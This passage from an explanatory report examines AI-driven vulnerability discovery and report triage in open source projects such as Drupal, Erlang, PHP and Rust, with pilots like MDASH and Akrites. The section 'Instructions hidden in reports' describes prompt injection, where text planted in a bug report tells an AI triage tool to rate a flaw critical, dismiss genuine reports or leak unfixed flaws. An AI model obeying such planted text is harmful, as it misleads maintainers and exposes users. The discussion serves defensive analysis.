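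Alpha-Omega has other money, including Citi's, and was already paying for engineers at foundations in 2025. The March grant has paid for additional security work if Alpha-Omega has kept up that spending and added the new posts, but it has paid for less than the list of ecosystems suggests if some of the new posts replace older ones. Alpha-Omega could clear this up by publishing its 2026 spending on engineers with the March money shown separately. Such a record may already exist, since AWS described its share as part of a pool "earmarked" for fixing vulnerabilities faster.

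Donations since March make it even harder to trace which money supports the engineers' work. An engineer's pay may come from one donation and the AI model they use from another, such as Anthropic's usage credits. Farriss thanked Alpha-Omega for funding and access to Anthropic's tools, and said the tools had made several of her team's findings possible. By the renewal, newer donations could also be paying some of the salaries.

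The contracts last six months, even though Alpha-Omega's practice is to keep a year's money in reserve for its staff grants. The Rust Foundation made any extension depend on funding, and the PHP Foundation also asked Dusch to plan for the time after the grant. Perl's foundation is already setting up a way for companies to sponsor the work.

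## Results reported by individual ecosystems

Drupal is the clearest example of what one of these grants has done. The Drupal Association, which supports the project, announced the award on 19 May 2026, according to *Drupal Association Secures Alpha-Omega Grant for AI-Era Security Work* (2026), an article on the Drupal news site The DropTimes. The Association reported results in July and October, and readers can check its main figure against Drupal's public security advisories. The PHP, Erlang and Rust foundations have also published results. Like the monthly reports to Alpha-Omega, these are recipients' accounts of their own work.

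### Why Drupal paid for reviewers

Drupal split its grant among one person to write fixes, two reviewers and an infrastructure engineer because one full-time engineer would have produced fixes faster than volunteers could review them.

If an engineer wrote ten fixes a week and volunteers had time to review four, 156 fixes would be waiting after six months, and somebody else might find the flaws in the meantime. A second engineer would lengthen the queue, but a paid reviewer who handled six fixes a week would stop it from growing.

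Farriss traces this reasoning to Drupal 8 Accelerate, an earlier programme that paid for work on Drupal 8. The Association learned from it to fund every step between a problem and its accepted solution. The infrastructure engineer, Neil Drumm, looks after Drupal.org, which builds and distributes packages and updates. An attacker who got into that system could reach many sites without finding a flaw in any of them.

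### Drupal's first six weeks

The team resolved ten security issues in its first six weeks, more than five times the pace promised in its proposal, which was at least eight in six months. The cautious target partly explains the difference. The Association had planned to spend the first three months mainly on understanding the problem and the next three on fixing issues and improving the process.

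Over the same six weeks, the team filed more than 30 issues, contributed to more than ten published advisories and CVEs, and helped with hundreds of incoming requests. One outside report described a critical flaw that could let an attacker insert their own objects into a running PHP program. Exploiting it required permission to write through JSON:API, an interface that lets other programs change a site's content, and a site that used an unusual type of data field, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Association Reports First Six Weeks of AI Security Initiative* (2026). The team helped release a fix quickly.

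It also built tools that the volunteers can keep:

- five "skills", which are sets of instructions for AI models, and rules for opengrep, a program that searches code for risky patterns, each aimed at one class of vulnerability;
- a system that goes through about 40,000 old emails from the security mailbox, labels each with the type of weakness it describes and flags duplicates.

The email system uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, so unpublished reports never leave Drupal's control. Kroah-Hartman had asked for tools that run locally, and a project may not need the strongest model to sort email.

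### Screening reports before people read them

The team had expected the main work to be finding and fixing flaws. By July, Farriss thought that adapting Drupal's process to the number of AI-assisted reports was harder and more interesting. The reports were also better than expected. Most of the new automation helped only after a report had entered the queue, for example with filing CVEs or analysing published advisories.

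She proposed moving some of the help to the point when reports arrive. Software would sort new reports, remove duplicates, and check that each one contained enough context and instructions for reproducing the flaw before a person read it. Core maintainers wanted to limit AI to a single triage step per issue, with no automated comments on every code change. The Association also planned to work with the maintainers and the security team to write a standard for AI-assisted reports.

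A check for completeness would catch vague reports but not well-presented fabrications. The false HTTP/3 report that curl received in 2025 looked complete, so it might have passed. The check might also reject a poorly written report of a real flaw. It would need to run each report's demonstration against the real software to catch fabrications, and allow appeals so that real flaws aren't missed.

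### 256 advisories in five months

Drupal published 256 security advisories from June to October 2026, slightly more than the 250 of the previous 30 months, as Farriss (2026) reported in *256 Advisories in Five Months*. She gave separate figures for three of the five months, which leaves 48 for July and August together:

| Period | Advisories | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Previous 30 months | 250 | 8 |
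| June 2026 | 28 | 28 |
| July and August 2026 | 48 | 24 |
| September 2026 | 74 | 74 |
| October 2026 | 106 | 106 |

The rise continued on 2 December, when the security team published 45 advisories, as many as it used to publish in five or six months. They covered 36 projects, and the team rated 14 of them critical, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Issues 45 Security Advisories Across 36 Contributed Projects* (2026).

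Nearly all the growth is in contributed projects, the add-ons maintained separately from Drupal's core. Drupal numbers its core advisories in order each year, and the security team's list, *Drupal core* (2026), shows number 16 on 14 October and number 17 on 18 November. Core therefore had at most 16 advisories in the first ten months of the year, so at least 240 of the 256 advisories must concern contributed projects.

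Farriss says that Drupal is as exposed to attack as it always was, and attributes the increase to AI making its flaws much easier to find. In The DropTimes' *Digital Matters Links Larger Drupal Advisory Batches to AI-Assisted Discovery* (2026), Digital Matters likewise argues that the larger batches of advisories reflect a change in how people find flaws, not a sudden decline in the quality of contributed projects.

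Evidence from outside Drupal supports this explanation. WordPress, another system for building websites, is not in the SEIR programme, but its *The Core Security Initiative* describes a substantial increase in security reports over the past year and attributes much of it to better AI models. The worldwide CVE total reached 88,601 by 29 October, up 125.3% on the same date in 2025, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide to GitHub's security advisories by the Node.js engineer Ulises Gascón. Drupal's monthly average rose much more, about sixfold, so something particular to Drupal probably added to the general trend. The grant is one possible cause, because its team searches for flaws and helps to publish them.

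Farriss says that the decision to fund the whole workflow kept the volunteer process moving. Alpha-Omega goes further on its blog, saying that the initiative and the grant "successfully managed" the surge. On the programme's page, it says only that the funded team helped the volunteers absorb the surge.

The more modest claim has better support. The team contributed to somewhat more than ten advisories and CVEs in its first six weeks, while Drupal published 28 advisories in June alone, so volunteers and outside maintainers probably handled most of the others without the team's help. Establishing that the surge is being managed would also require knowing how many valid reports are still waiting and how long they have waited.

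### How to read a rise in advisories

Like the CVE count, the number of advisories can rise because people find or report more flaws. It can also rise because the security team works faster and clears old reports. If each flaw gets one advisory, the relation for any month is:

Advisories published = valid flaws reported − growth of the backlog

The 106 advisories Drupal published in October do not show whether its team kept pace with incoming reports. If 106 valid reports arrived that month, it did. If 60 arrived, it also cleared 46 old ones. If 200 arrived, it fell behind by 94, even though it published more advisories than ever.

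Advisory counts also depend on how a team groups flaws. On 9 September, Drupal published 20 advisories, 11 of them for a single login add-on, SAML SSO. One new version fixed all 11, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Team Publishes 20 Contributed-Project Advisories, 11 for SAML SSO* (2026). If the team had covered those 11 flaws in one advisory, the day's count would have been ten.

Some advisories come without a fix. If nobody resolves a known flaw, Drupal can mark the project unsupported, which leaves sites that use it with no safe version to install. This happened to 16 contributed projects in ten weeks, according to The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Team Marks 16 Contributed Projects Unsupported in Ten Weeks*. A volunteer may offer to take over such a project and repair it privately with the security team. Until that happens, both users and attackers can learn from the notice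 which project is vulnerable.

A fix protects only the sites that install it. Drupal disclosed a highly critical flaw in its installer on 18 November, and attackers were exploiting it on live sites by the following evening. After the December batch of advisories, some administrators had to delete old database exports, review permissions or change settings as well as update.

For these reasons, a higher count does not directly show that software is more or less safe. Each fix leaves attackers one fewer flaw to use, and a project that publishes no flaws may not have looked for any. But the count omits the flaws that remain, and it gives a minor problem in a rarely used add-on the same weight as a site takeover. More informative measures would be the time from report to fix, the size of the backlog and the share of sites that install an update within a few days.

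No recipient has a comparison group either. WordPress could serve as a rough comparison for Drupal, since both are used to build websites and both are receiving more security reports. If both projects published their repair times before and after May 2026, a larger improvement at Drupal would be only weak evidence that the grant helped, because WordPress has started its own security initiative.

### From a finished fix to an installable update

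Drupal's core maintainers have run into a limit after review, when they prepare security releases. They build each security update from the last published version and add only the security fixes, a policy they adopted in 2011 so that site owners would not have to accept unrelated changes in an urgent update. But the code has usually changed since that version, so maintainers have to prepare each fix separately for every supported branch and reconcile it with newer work.

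A single Drupal release session in November 2025 required 39 separate sets of changes and ran past its scheduled end, according to *Drupal Core Maintainers Seek Security Release Changes Amid Funding Shortfall* (Jason, 2026). The maintainers estimate that a hypothetical release with six advisories across seven branches could require up to 86 sets, or about two for each fix on each branch. The November session predates the grant, so the recent surge did not create this problem.

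At most 16 of the 256 advisories were for Drupal core, so the surge may also affect core releases less than might be expected from the total. But core advisories affect the most sites, because every Drupal site runs core.

Drupal has since reduced its maintainers' work by cutting security support for each minor release (a new numbered version within the same generation) to eight months. Site owners now have about two months to upgrade once the next minor release arrives, according to Abbas (2026), in *Drupal Cuts Minor-Release Security Support to Eight Months Amid Funding Strain*. Abbas links the decision to rising reports and shrinking funds for release management. The maintainers estimate that each branch they stop supporting would save about 12 sets of changes in a session with six advisories.

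A grant for fixers and reviewers could not prevent this, and it may have added to the release managers' work if it brought them more finished fixes. The Association's decision to fund the whole workflow was sound, but its grant did not cover the people who assemble releases. In July, Farriss had named release management as one of the roles that needed lasting funding.

### Erlang and Elixir

Erlang and Elixir are related programming languages, often used for systems that must handle many connections at once. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which serves both, reported an even steeper rise than Drupal's, from one CVE in January 2026 to 80 in August. It puts the growth at 60% a month, although a rise from one to 80 in seven months is about 87% a month. The rate depends heavily on the starting figure, and would be about 53% if there had been four CVEs in January.

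Much of this rise came from the foundation's own search. After a conference in April, Peter Ullrich tried AI on the ecosystem's code out of curiosity and found a flaw that received a CVE identifier. He and Jonatan Männchen, the foundation's security chief, then went through its core software and kept finding more. The foundation says their curiosity turned to interest and then to panic, at a pace they could not sustain. Alpha-Omega's grant arrived after this work began.

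With the grant, the foundation set out to scan the 1,000 most used packages on Hex, the ecosystem's registry. By early September it had scanned 100 of them, along with the two languages' code and Hex itself. About a third of the findings were vulnerabilities, another third were ordinary bugs, and the rest produced nothing useful. Nearly half of the scanned projects had at least one vulnerability, and the work had led to more than 200 CVEs, some not yet public.

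These proportions are among the most useful figures any recipient has published, because they include the failures. If the findings behind August's 80 CVEs divided in the same proportions, staff had to judge about 240 findings that month. The foundation had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time employees for this, or roughly 225 hours. That is less than an hour per finding, compared with Robinson's estimate of two to eight hours per report.

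Good tools, help from package maintainers, and reports that arrived already checked may each explain part of the gap. The foundation's own explanation is that 1.3 employees are not enough.

The foundation also had trouble publishing the flaws it had confirmed. It has the authority to assign CVE numbers, but the process its staff used, built on GitHub's automation tools, could not handle the volume. They rebuilt it twice while reports kept coming. The result was Varsel, a purpose-built system that lets more people work on undisclosed flaws without giving everyone access to all of them. The published count therefore depended partly on how fast this process ran, and a jump after a rebuild could include flaws that staff had confirmed weeks earlier.

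Hex has also let people report flaws directly through the registry since 18 August. The foundation wants maintainers to manage more of the disclosure, and projects to scan their own code and sort the findings. That would spread the work over more people, but it would again depend on maintainers who have no time to spare.

### PHP's libraries and PHP itself

Volker Dusch leads the work on PHP, the language Drupal and WordPress are written in. He started by asking maintainers what they needed. In his first month he talked to 35 of them, recruited volunteers, and scanned more than 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages and nearly all the large frameworks.

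Dusch shared hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, which led to nearly 100 public fixes, according to the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*. He counted one repair as a single fix even though about 200 code repositories received it through a common template. Counting every repository would have made his total about three times as high. Readers need to know how fixes were counted to compare ecosystems, but few recipients explain this.

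Dusch received few requests for help with incoming reports. Maintainers told him that the reports had improved considerably, and many used their own coding agents to check them. Those who worked with him offered to validate his findings themselves, so he concentrated on programs that reproduce the flaws. They mostly needed him when a case was too complex for the available models or when a model refused to help write an exploit. His access to models with fewer restrictions on security work helped in those cases.

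AI tools produced worse results on PHP itself than on ordinary PHP packages, because the code that runs a programming language is complicated and it is less clear which attacks it must withstand. Many people try new security tools on PHP itself because it is so popular. Dusch said in June that he had not yet been able to help much with PHP's core, and that he planned to do more.

By September the PHP Foundation had added a second person, Daniel Scherzer, to work briefly on core issues that do not count as vulnerabilities. It expects these repairs to prevent future reports, since the next person to scan the code won't find the same weaknesses. This is a sensible use of money, although the repairs would not show up in a count of advisories.

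A separate team of volunteers and foundation contractors decides what to do about reports on PHP's core. They don't give a verdict until someone has read the report and tried to reproduce the flaw. On 14 October, Daubois (2026) explained this in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* to people who had been waiting for weeks, and asked companies to help pay for the work.

A week later, the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. In one, PHP could reach its memory limit while preparing internal data and later treat the incomplete data as valid. The PHP Foundation urged everyone who runs PHP to update immediately in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

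Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that a 2024 security audit had found signs of the memory flaw. Nobody then knew how to use the flaw to run code. Every possible fix also risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or forcing changes in many extensions maintained by others. The security team decides by consensus, and according to the foundation it "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice". Only a few developers knew that part of PHP well enough, and they had other duties, so work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. The fix became urgent in August 2026, after an outside review by AI companies.

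More scanning would not have removed this obstacle, because an auditor had already pointed out the problem. PHP needed a way to choose a repair and experts with enough time to compare the options. The case also shows that a count of flaws doesn't measure how many sites are at risk. These two flaws add only two entries to the CVE catalogue, but they put more sites at risk than most of Drupal's 256 advisories. A Drupal site with every Drupal update installed could still have been vulnerable, because Drupal runs on PHP.

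### Rust and FreeBSD

Rust's engineer, Jacob Finkelman, began by building a database to decide which packages to examine first. In his first month he scanned more than 200 of the most important ones and worked with their owners to fix the valid findings. Alpha-Omega's summary of that month gives no number of flaws found or fixed.

The Rust Foundation also made Finkelman the contact for outside reports, including those from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. He has since recommended that projects without a threat model write one sentence about what the project is for and what it is not for, as an easy way to reduce bad reports. AI scanners and maintainers can then use that sentence to judge whether a finding matters, and the project can write a full threat model later.

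The Rust Foundation also sponsors an experiment that scans new packages as people publish them and flags suspicious ones for a person to check. *Needles, Haystacks, and Numbers Between 0 and 1* (Rust Foundation, 2026) describes this as a search for malicious packages. Finkelman's job is mainly to find unintentional mistakes in useful packages, so the results of the two efforts should not be added together.

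FreeBSD's project uses AI to help find vulnerabilities, first in the kernel and then in the rest of the system and its add-on software, but people write every patch by hand. This rule is stricter than the approach at Drupal and PHP, which also use AI for repairs. It will probably make each repair slower, but it should make errors less likely because whoever writes the patch has to understand the flaw. In Kroah-Hartman's test for the Linux kernel, about a third of the AI-written fixes were wrong, which gives some support to FreeBSD's caution. Alpha-Omega's page describes only the launch of the FreeBSD project, so it doesn't yet show how well this approach works.

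### Reviewers' time and lasting money

Drupal, Erlang and PHP's core had plenty of findings but too few people with the knowledge to judge them or approve repairs, and the shortage differed in each. Drupal paid for reviewers and then found that its release managers were overstretched. Erlang needed staff to confirm flaws and publish CVEs, and PHP needed the few developers who understand its core. Giving every ecosystem the same help would therefore miss some of the worst shortages.

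PHP package maintainers are the main exception, because many could check reports with their own AI tools. Dusch had scanned the most downloaded packages, whose maintainers may be more active than most, so their experience may not apply to neglected projects. Still, it suggests that active maintainers may mainly need good findings, a program that reproduces each flaw and access to a capable model, while projects with absent or overloaded maintainers need someone else to do the work.

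The ecosystems also differ on where to triage reports. Drupal wants a shared check before reports reach its volunteers, and Rust has an engineer who screens them. Erlang's foundation is instead giving individual maintainers more control. A central team can recognise duplicates and build expertise, but it can become a bottleneck, as Erlang's foundation found.

Drupal, Erlang and PHP all say they need funding that outlasts the grant. They would benefit from such funding, but their experience gives them good reasons to ask for it. New models keep finding flaws in code that people have already scanned, so one search is not enough. According to the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *The EEF Operates our Ecosystem CNA*, the foundation's office for assigning CVEs needs professional staff as well as volunteers because the work is sensitive and complex, and it depends on sponsors and on industry and government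 grants.

The recipients have different funders in mind. Farriss wants Drupal's community to own a lasting funding model, and the Erlang foundation tells its community that "no one is coming to save us". The PHP Foundation appeals to companies that use the language. After the October flaws, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) listed five steps that government policymakers could take to protect shared software. Alpha-Omega's renewal gives the recipients another six months to find such funding, although most foundations with earlier staff grants have not found it.

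## Trials of tools that check and sort reports

Drupal, Erlang and PHP's core lack the people to judge reports, and software can do part of that work. A triage tool, usually built around a language model, examines each report before a maintainer reads it. It has to get missing details, reproduce the flaw, compare it with the project's threat model, merge duplicates, rank the rest by urgency and propose a fix. Several groups now use such tools, but few have published figures on how often the tools are right.

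### One report from arrival to fix

Someone might report that a small library for unpacking zip archives has a flaw that lets a specially made archive write files outside the folder the user chose, which could let an attacker replace a program on the user's machine. The AI-written report rates the flaw critical but omits the library's version and the archive itself.

A tool can notice both gaps and ask the reporter to fill them. Robinson told Axios that many reporters can't explain what they submitted, so the answer may never come. The Eclipse Foundation suggests that maintainers should also get the prompt and the details of the AI run, because a model's polished report can omit failed attempts and present guesses as facts. If the reporter doesn't reply, a person has to decide whether to close the report, since the flaw may be real even if the reporter can't explain it.

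Suppose the archive arrives, and the tool installs the library on an isolated machine, unpacks the archive and finds a new file outside the chosen folder. This step is the easiest to automate, because the tool only has to check whether the file is there. A failed attempt would prove less, since the flaw might appear only on Windows or with an unusual setting. A person should therefore look at a serious report before closing it.

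The library's threat model treats archives as untrusted and the program that calls the library as trusted. The reported flaw is in scope because the attacker needs to control only the archive. The report's other complaint, that the calling program can choose a system folder as the destination, is accurate but out of scope because that program is trusted. A tool can apply a written rule like this one. Without such a rule, a maintainer has to decide what the library promises, and AI is a poor substitute for the maintainer's judgment. In his October slides, Stenberg called AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

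A week earlier, someone else reported that an archive can also write outside the folder if it contains a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. Both reports name the same function and describe the same result, so a tool might merge them. But misleading file names and links need separate checks, and a maintainer who fixed only one would leave the other vulnerability in place. Someone who knows the code has to confirm that two reports have the same cause.

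The tool can estimate urgency from what an attacker would need and gain, but it probably has no data showing that a large backup service uses the library to unpack strangers' files. A maintainer who knows this may decide that the fix can't wait for the next planned release.

Finally, the tool proposes a patch that rejects every file name with two dots in a row. The attack now fails and all the library's tests pass, but the patch also rejects a harmless file called "notes..txt" and doesn't fix the link problem.

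Such patches are common. Diecks (2026) reported in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that researchers had reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found 20–40% of them wrong, although they had passed every automated check. The researchers work on OSS-CRS, a framework for running AI systems that find and fix bugs. It grew out of a competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Combining several systems and choosing the patch most likely to be correct did at least as well as the best single system, but some of the chosen patches were still wrong.

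This is one of the few measured results on any step of triage, and it means a person who understands the code must approve each fix. OpenSSF took in OSS-CRS in April 2026 and said it would provide people to check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. That is close to the triage help it promised in March, though Diecks did not mention the grant or say how many people would do this checking. OpenSSF and CNCF's guide for maintainers and researchers, *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), came out in May.

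### Triage work that Alpha-Omega paid for

OSTIF's team in the SEIR programme, made up of three senior and three intermediate researchers, is called Project V-LAT, after a type of firefighting plane. The team uses its own AI instructions and testing software to find flaws, mainly in projects with little support, and checks a project's whole queue of findings before contacting its maintainers. According to Woeste, a researcher personally decides whether each of the roughly 450 reported issues is in scope and checks any fix that comes with it. A researcher also submits the report, so maintainers deal with a person throughout.

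At Robinson's two to eight hours per report, 450 issues would take 900 to 3,600 hours, or about 4 to 15 weeks for six people working full time, so the backlog is manageable if it stops growing. Woeste's account describes the method but gives no results, such as how many of the issues were real or how many have a fix.

There is even less evidence for OSTIF's written procedure for validating reports. Drupal's use of it shows that another ecosystem found it practical, but Farriss gave no error rate. OSTIF does have relevant experience, having verified and disclosed vulnerabilities that AI systems found in the DARPA competition. In a mid-2026 update, Woeste also promised a policy on how OSTIF's own security teams use AI.

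At Node.js, Ulises Gascón's library of AI skills includes patch review. Several AI models do a "blind" review of every nontrivial security patch, alongside a human review. Wagar-Dirks wrote that this review was already in regular use when the grant began. She did not say how many bad patches the models had caught, or how often they had objected to good ones.

Rafael Gonzaga, who prepares Node.js security releases, built a separate tool. It compares a report with the threat model, previously accepted CVEs, known types of weakness and earlier reports, then returns a confidence score and a severity estimate. The OpenJS Foundation (2026) described it as a beta version in its second-quarter update. The project wants the tool because reports are arriving faster. According to the same update, Node.js received 65 of the 352 reports from the two years to the end of March in that month.

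Poor reports were still a large problem in the JavaScript ecosystem. Maintainers of Express and Lodash, two widely used packages, reject 70–90% of the reports they receive. Most reports to curl and the kernel's security list were good by then, so a filter could save much more time at Express than at curl.

How much such a tool helps maintainers depends on two error rates that the Node.js team has not given. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are valid, and a tool correctly rejects 90% of the invalid ones but also wrongly rejects 5% of the valid ones. It would pass on 8 invalid and 19 valid reports. Maintainers would read 27 reports instead of 100 but miss one real vulnerability. They could find it by checking a sample of the rejected reports, but that would take up some of the time saved.

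### Saying what a project is for

Jacob Finkelman, the Rust engineer, wants projects to state their purpose in one sentence, which would help before anyone sends a report. According to Alpha-Omega's summary, he thinks a rough answer is better than none. The imaginary zip library could say that it unpacks untrusted archives into a folder chosen by a trusted program. A scanner could then drop the complaint about the destination folder and still report the dangerous archive.

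Alpha-Omega says on its blog that such a statement can "drastically reduce" noisy reports, but gives no measurements. The best evidence comes from an informal test on curl, which has a much longer policy. In *not a security issue* (2026), Andrew Nesbitt described running a couple of AI-assisted scanners on curl's code. The scanners read curl's disclosure policy, which lists 16 kinds of bug that do not count as vulnerabilities and explains why.

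One scanner found that curl could crash when it processed a very long list of form fields. It built a 150,000-line configuration file to prove this, then classed the crash as an ordinary bug because an attacker would first have to get the user to run curl with that file. Nesbitt saw less noise than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy. But he gave no counts, and curl's code is unusually well tested, so the policy may not explain the whole difference.

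The reasons in the policy probably matter as much as the list of what is out of scope. curl's policy explains that applications must already cope with stalled connections, and a tool can apply that argument to a bug nobody listed. A scanner can infer little about a new case from "Denial of service is out of scope" alone. Finkelman's single sentence is much quicker to write but will settle fewer cases. As Nesbitt acknowledges, neither approach helps with a person who pastes an invented flaw into a form without looking at the project.

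### Instructions hidden in reports

A scanner that follows a policy file is acting on text it found while working. The same ability creates a risk when a model reads reports from strangers, because it receives both its instructions and the reports as text and can mistake part of a report for an instruction. Winser said on the OpenSSF podcast that people had suggested using AI for triage, and that this invites such attacks, known as prompt injection.

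The report on the zip library could contain an instruction, perhaps in a comment inside the demonstration program, for any AI reader to rate the flaw critical. The damage depends on what the tool is allowed to do. If it only suggests a score, one report moves up the queue. If it can close reports, an attacker could have it dismiss a genuine report about a flaw they are already exploiting. A tool that can read the whole private inbox and answer reporters might send an attacker the details of unfixed flaws.

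Winser wants maintainers to control their own AI tools and to get skills from people they have reason to trust. This protects the tool's instructions from tampering, but the hostile text arrives in the report, so a tool using a trustworthy skill can still process it. He prefers that projects defend themselves by finding and fixing their flaws first, but this doesn't stop strangers from sending reports.

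Other practices limit the damage, even though their authors mostly adopted them for different reasons:

- V-LAT's researchers review every issue themselves, so a model's verdict is never final.
- Drupal's core maintainers want AI confined to one triage step.
- Node.js's minimum reputation score, which OpenJS Foundation's *OpenJS Security Update Q1 26* (2026) puts at 1.0, depends on the reporter's record, so nothing written in the new report can change it.

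One hidden line in a report could mislead every model that reads it, so using several models offers less protection than it might seem to. The Eclipse Foundation's request for the reporter's prompt creates a similar risk, because a prompt consists of instructions that a maintainer can read safely but a triage model might follow. Neither Winser nor the makers of these tools gave results from a test with planted instructions, so the size of the risk is unknown.

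### The MDASH pilot

GitHub and Microsoft, both donors to the March grant, ran the best documented trial outside it, testing a Microsoft system called MDASH. *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026) explained that MDASH uses teams of AI agents to look for flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them. In the trial, MDASH searched six open source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. Wolf and Cochran wrote that the trial began with thousands of raw findings and ended with 99 private reports.

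*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, describes the steps Microsoft and GitHub took before contacting maintainers. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model did the first scan, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a specific repair. These manual checks took about two days per project on average.

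If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at most one in 20 raw findings became a report. The total included duplicates, so the others were not necessarily false. Still, a project running the same scanner without this help would have had to sort the findings itself.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws. Only 14 of the fixes were in official releases, so users could install fixes for 14% of the reported flaws. These counts come from GitHub and Microsoft. Maintainers accepted at least 56% of the reports, but the full acceptance rate is unknown because they may have rejected some of the other 44 and not yet reached others.

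A tracker from the security company Trail of Bits, covering a similar effort, allows a rough comparison. It lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases. Projects had merged fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, and another 213 fixes were awaiting a decision. The remaining 1,357 are listed as "reported + confirmed", but the total includes reports closed during triage, so some of those 1,357 may be invalid. MDASH's higher share of fixes could come from its careful checks, but it could equally come from its small number of projects, with about 17 reports each, and from how it chose them.

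All six also had support from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund. A neglected project with one volunteer would probably have fixed fewer flaws. The pilot had no comparison group of maintainers who received unchecked reports, so it is impossible to tell how much of the result was due to the checking. Microsoft announced a new version of its security model at the same time and had a commercial reason to present the pilot well.

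An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a report usually took 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. The pilot's manual checks took about an hour of work per report if one researcher spent the two days on each project, and almost seven hours if all seven did. So the pilot may not have reduced the total human work on each valid report, but it moved much of that work from maintainers to paid researchers, which is still a considerable help to volunteers.

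This approach would be hard to extend to Alpha-Omega's 10,000 projects. Even at two working days per project, the checks would take one researcher 20,000 working days, or about 91 years. Anthropic's OSS Scanner instead sends model-written reports to projects that opt in, with no human review beforehand, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. That can reach many more projects, but it leaves all the checking to the maintainers.

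Paying to have reports checked also does not get the flaws fixed. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. But in Stenberg's experience at curl, the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. A tool that checks reports well would therefore help curl more than Netty.

### Akrites

Akrites, the Linux Foundation's joint repair effort, tries to do this work for many projects at once. Each member pays a fee based on its membership tier and lends one to ten engineers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The DropTimes' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response* describes the terms more loosely, as engineers, expertise or funding. It lists 19 founding participants, counting Microsoft and GitHub as one, so the stricter terms would supply 19 to 190 engineers.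 The founding participants include all the companies behind the March grant. Alpha-Omega has also promised seed funding.

Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, described how a report should pass through the system. The shared team ranks reports from AI tools and member organisations using lists of issues that members define. It checks each report's demonstration, tests and suggested fix, then uses AI to find duplicates. Engineers take the patch to the project's maintainers, following the project's disclosure rules. Akrites publishes the details once the maintainers have accepted the patch and the agreed period of secrecy has ended.

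Validating reports before merging duplicates may waste some effort. If the team does work in that order, and Robinson's estimate of 30% duplicates is right, 300 of every 1,000 validations repeat earlier work. The ranking also favours software that paying members use. That is understandable, since they fund the team, but a library that matters mainly to schools or small charities could wait a long time.

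Akrites requires reporters to submit a patch. This gives maintainers something they have asked for and discourages people who would otherwise send only a claim, but it doesn't guarantee that the patch is good. Robinson said the system was designed to take in tens of thousands of reports and produce "dozens to hundreds" of patches a day. If 100 AI-written patches a day failed as often as the 630 that the OSS-CRS researchers reviewed, 20 to 40 would be wrong despite passing every automated check. The lent engineers would have to catch those, and maintainers would still have to review the rest.

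A single channel could also make leaks less likely. According to the open letter that accompanied the launch, the risk of a leak rises with each additional party that knows about an unpublished flaw. A central system reduces the number of separate copies of that information, but a break-in there could expose thousands of unfixed flaws at once.

Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September. There appear to be no public figures since then for how many reports it has confirmed or how many patches maintainers have accepted. Robinson runs the system, and the estimate of duplicates and the figures for daily capacity are his own. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, which had not joined any of the new coalitions, told Infosecurity Magazine that promoting such a project is much easier than coordinating disclosure on a large scale, and that public evidence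 of disclosures would be the proof. Akrites wants to judge its success by whether users have installed the patches, which is an even harder test.

The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance, a related group of banks, plans to send its findings through Akrites. It reported that in a pilot before its June launch, it repaired older versions of four Java frameworks and tested the process with three member banks. It first released the repaired versions only to members.

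## Early access to AI models and training for maintainers

Alpha-Omega wants maintainers to search their own code with AI, ideally before attackers have equally strong models. By early December 2026, neither Alpha-Omega nor OpenSSF had published a count towards either target, 10,000 projects or 100,000 maintainers. The closest figure is the projected 2,500 engagements by Alpha-Omega's security engineers, which may include the same project several times.

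On OpenSSF's podcast, Robinson asked Winser what they would be talking about at the end of 2026. Winser named the targets of 10,000 projects and 100,000 maintainers, called them "big hand wavy goals" and said he would be pretty happy to reach even 20% of them. That would be 2,000 projects and 20,000 maintainers.

### The argument for early access

The second target relies on a sequence of events:

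1. An AI company builds a model that finds flaws earlier models missed, and lets selected defenders use it first.
2. The defenders search important software, confirm what they find and tell the maintainers.
3. The maintainers fix the flaws and publish new versions.
4. Users install the new versions.
5. Attackers get a model of the same ability and find that many of the flaws have gone.

For any one flaw, the defenders win if:

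Time to find and confirm + time to fix and release + time for users to update < length of the head start

Suppose these steps take 30, 90 and 45 days, or 165 in total. A head start of 180 days leaves 15 days to spare. If the fix takes 120 days instead of 90, users are protected 15 days after the head start ends.

Early access is worthwhile even if attackers sometimes find a flaw first, because a late fix still shortens the time they have to use it. But attackers can also learn from each fix where the flaw was. For OpenAI's maintainer programme, Patch the Planet, the security company Trail of Bits built a system that searches other projects for mistakes similar to those in published CVEs. An attacker with a comparable model could do the same with every new fix, so a project that repairs a common mistake early may expose slower projects that share it.

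### Flaws found and flaws fixed

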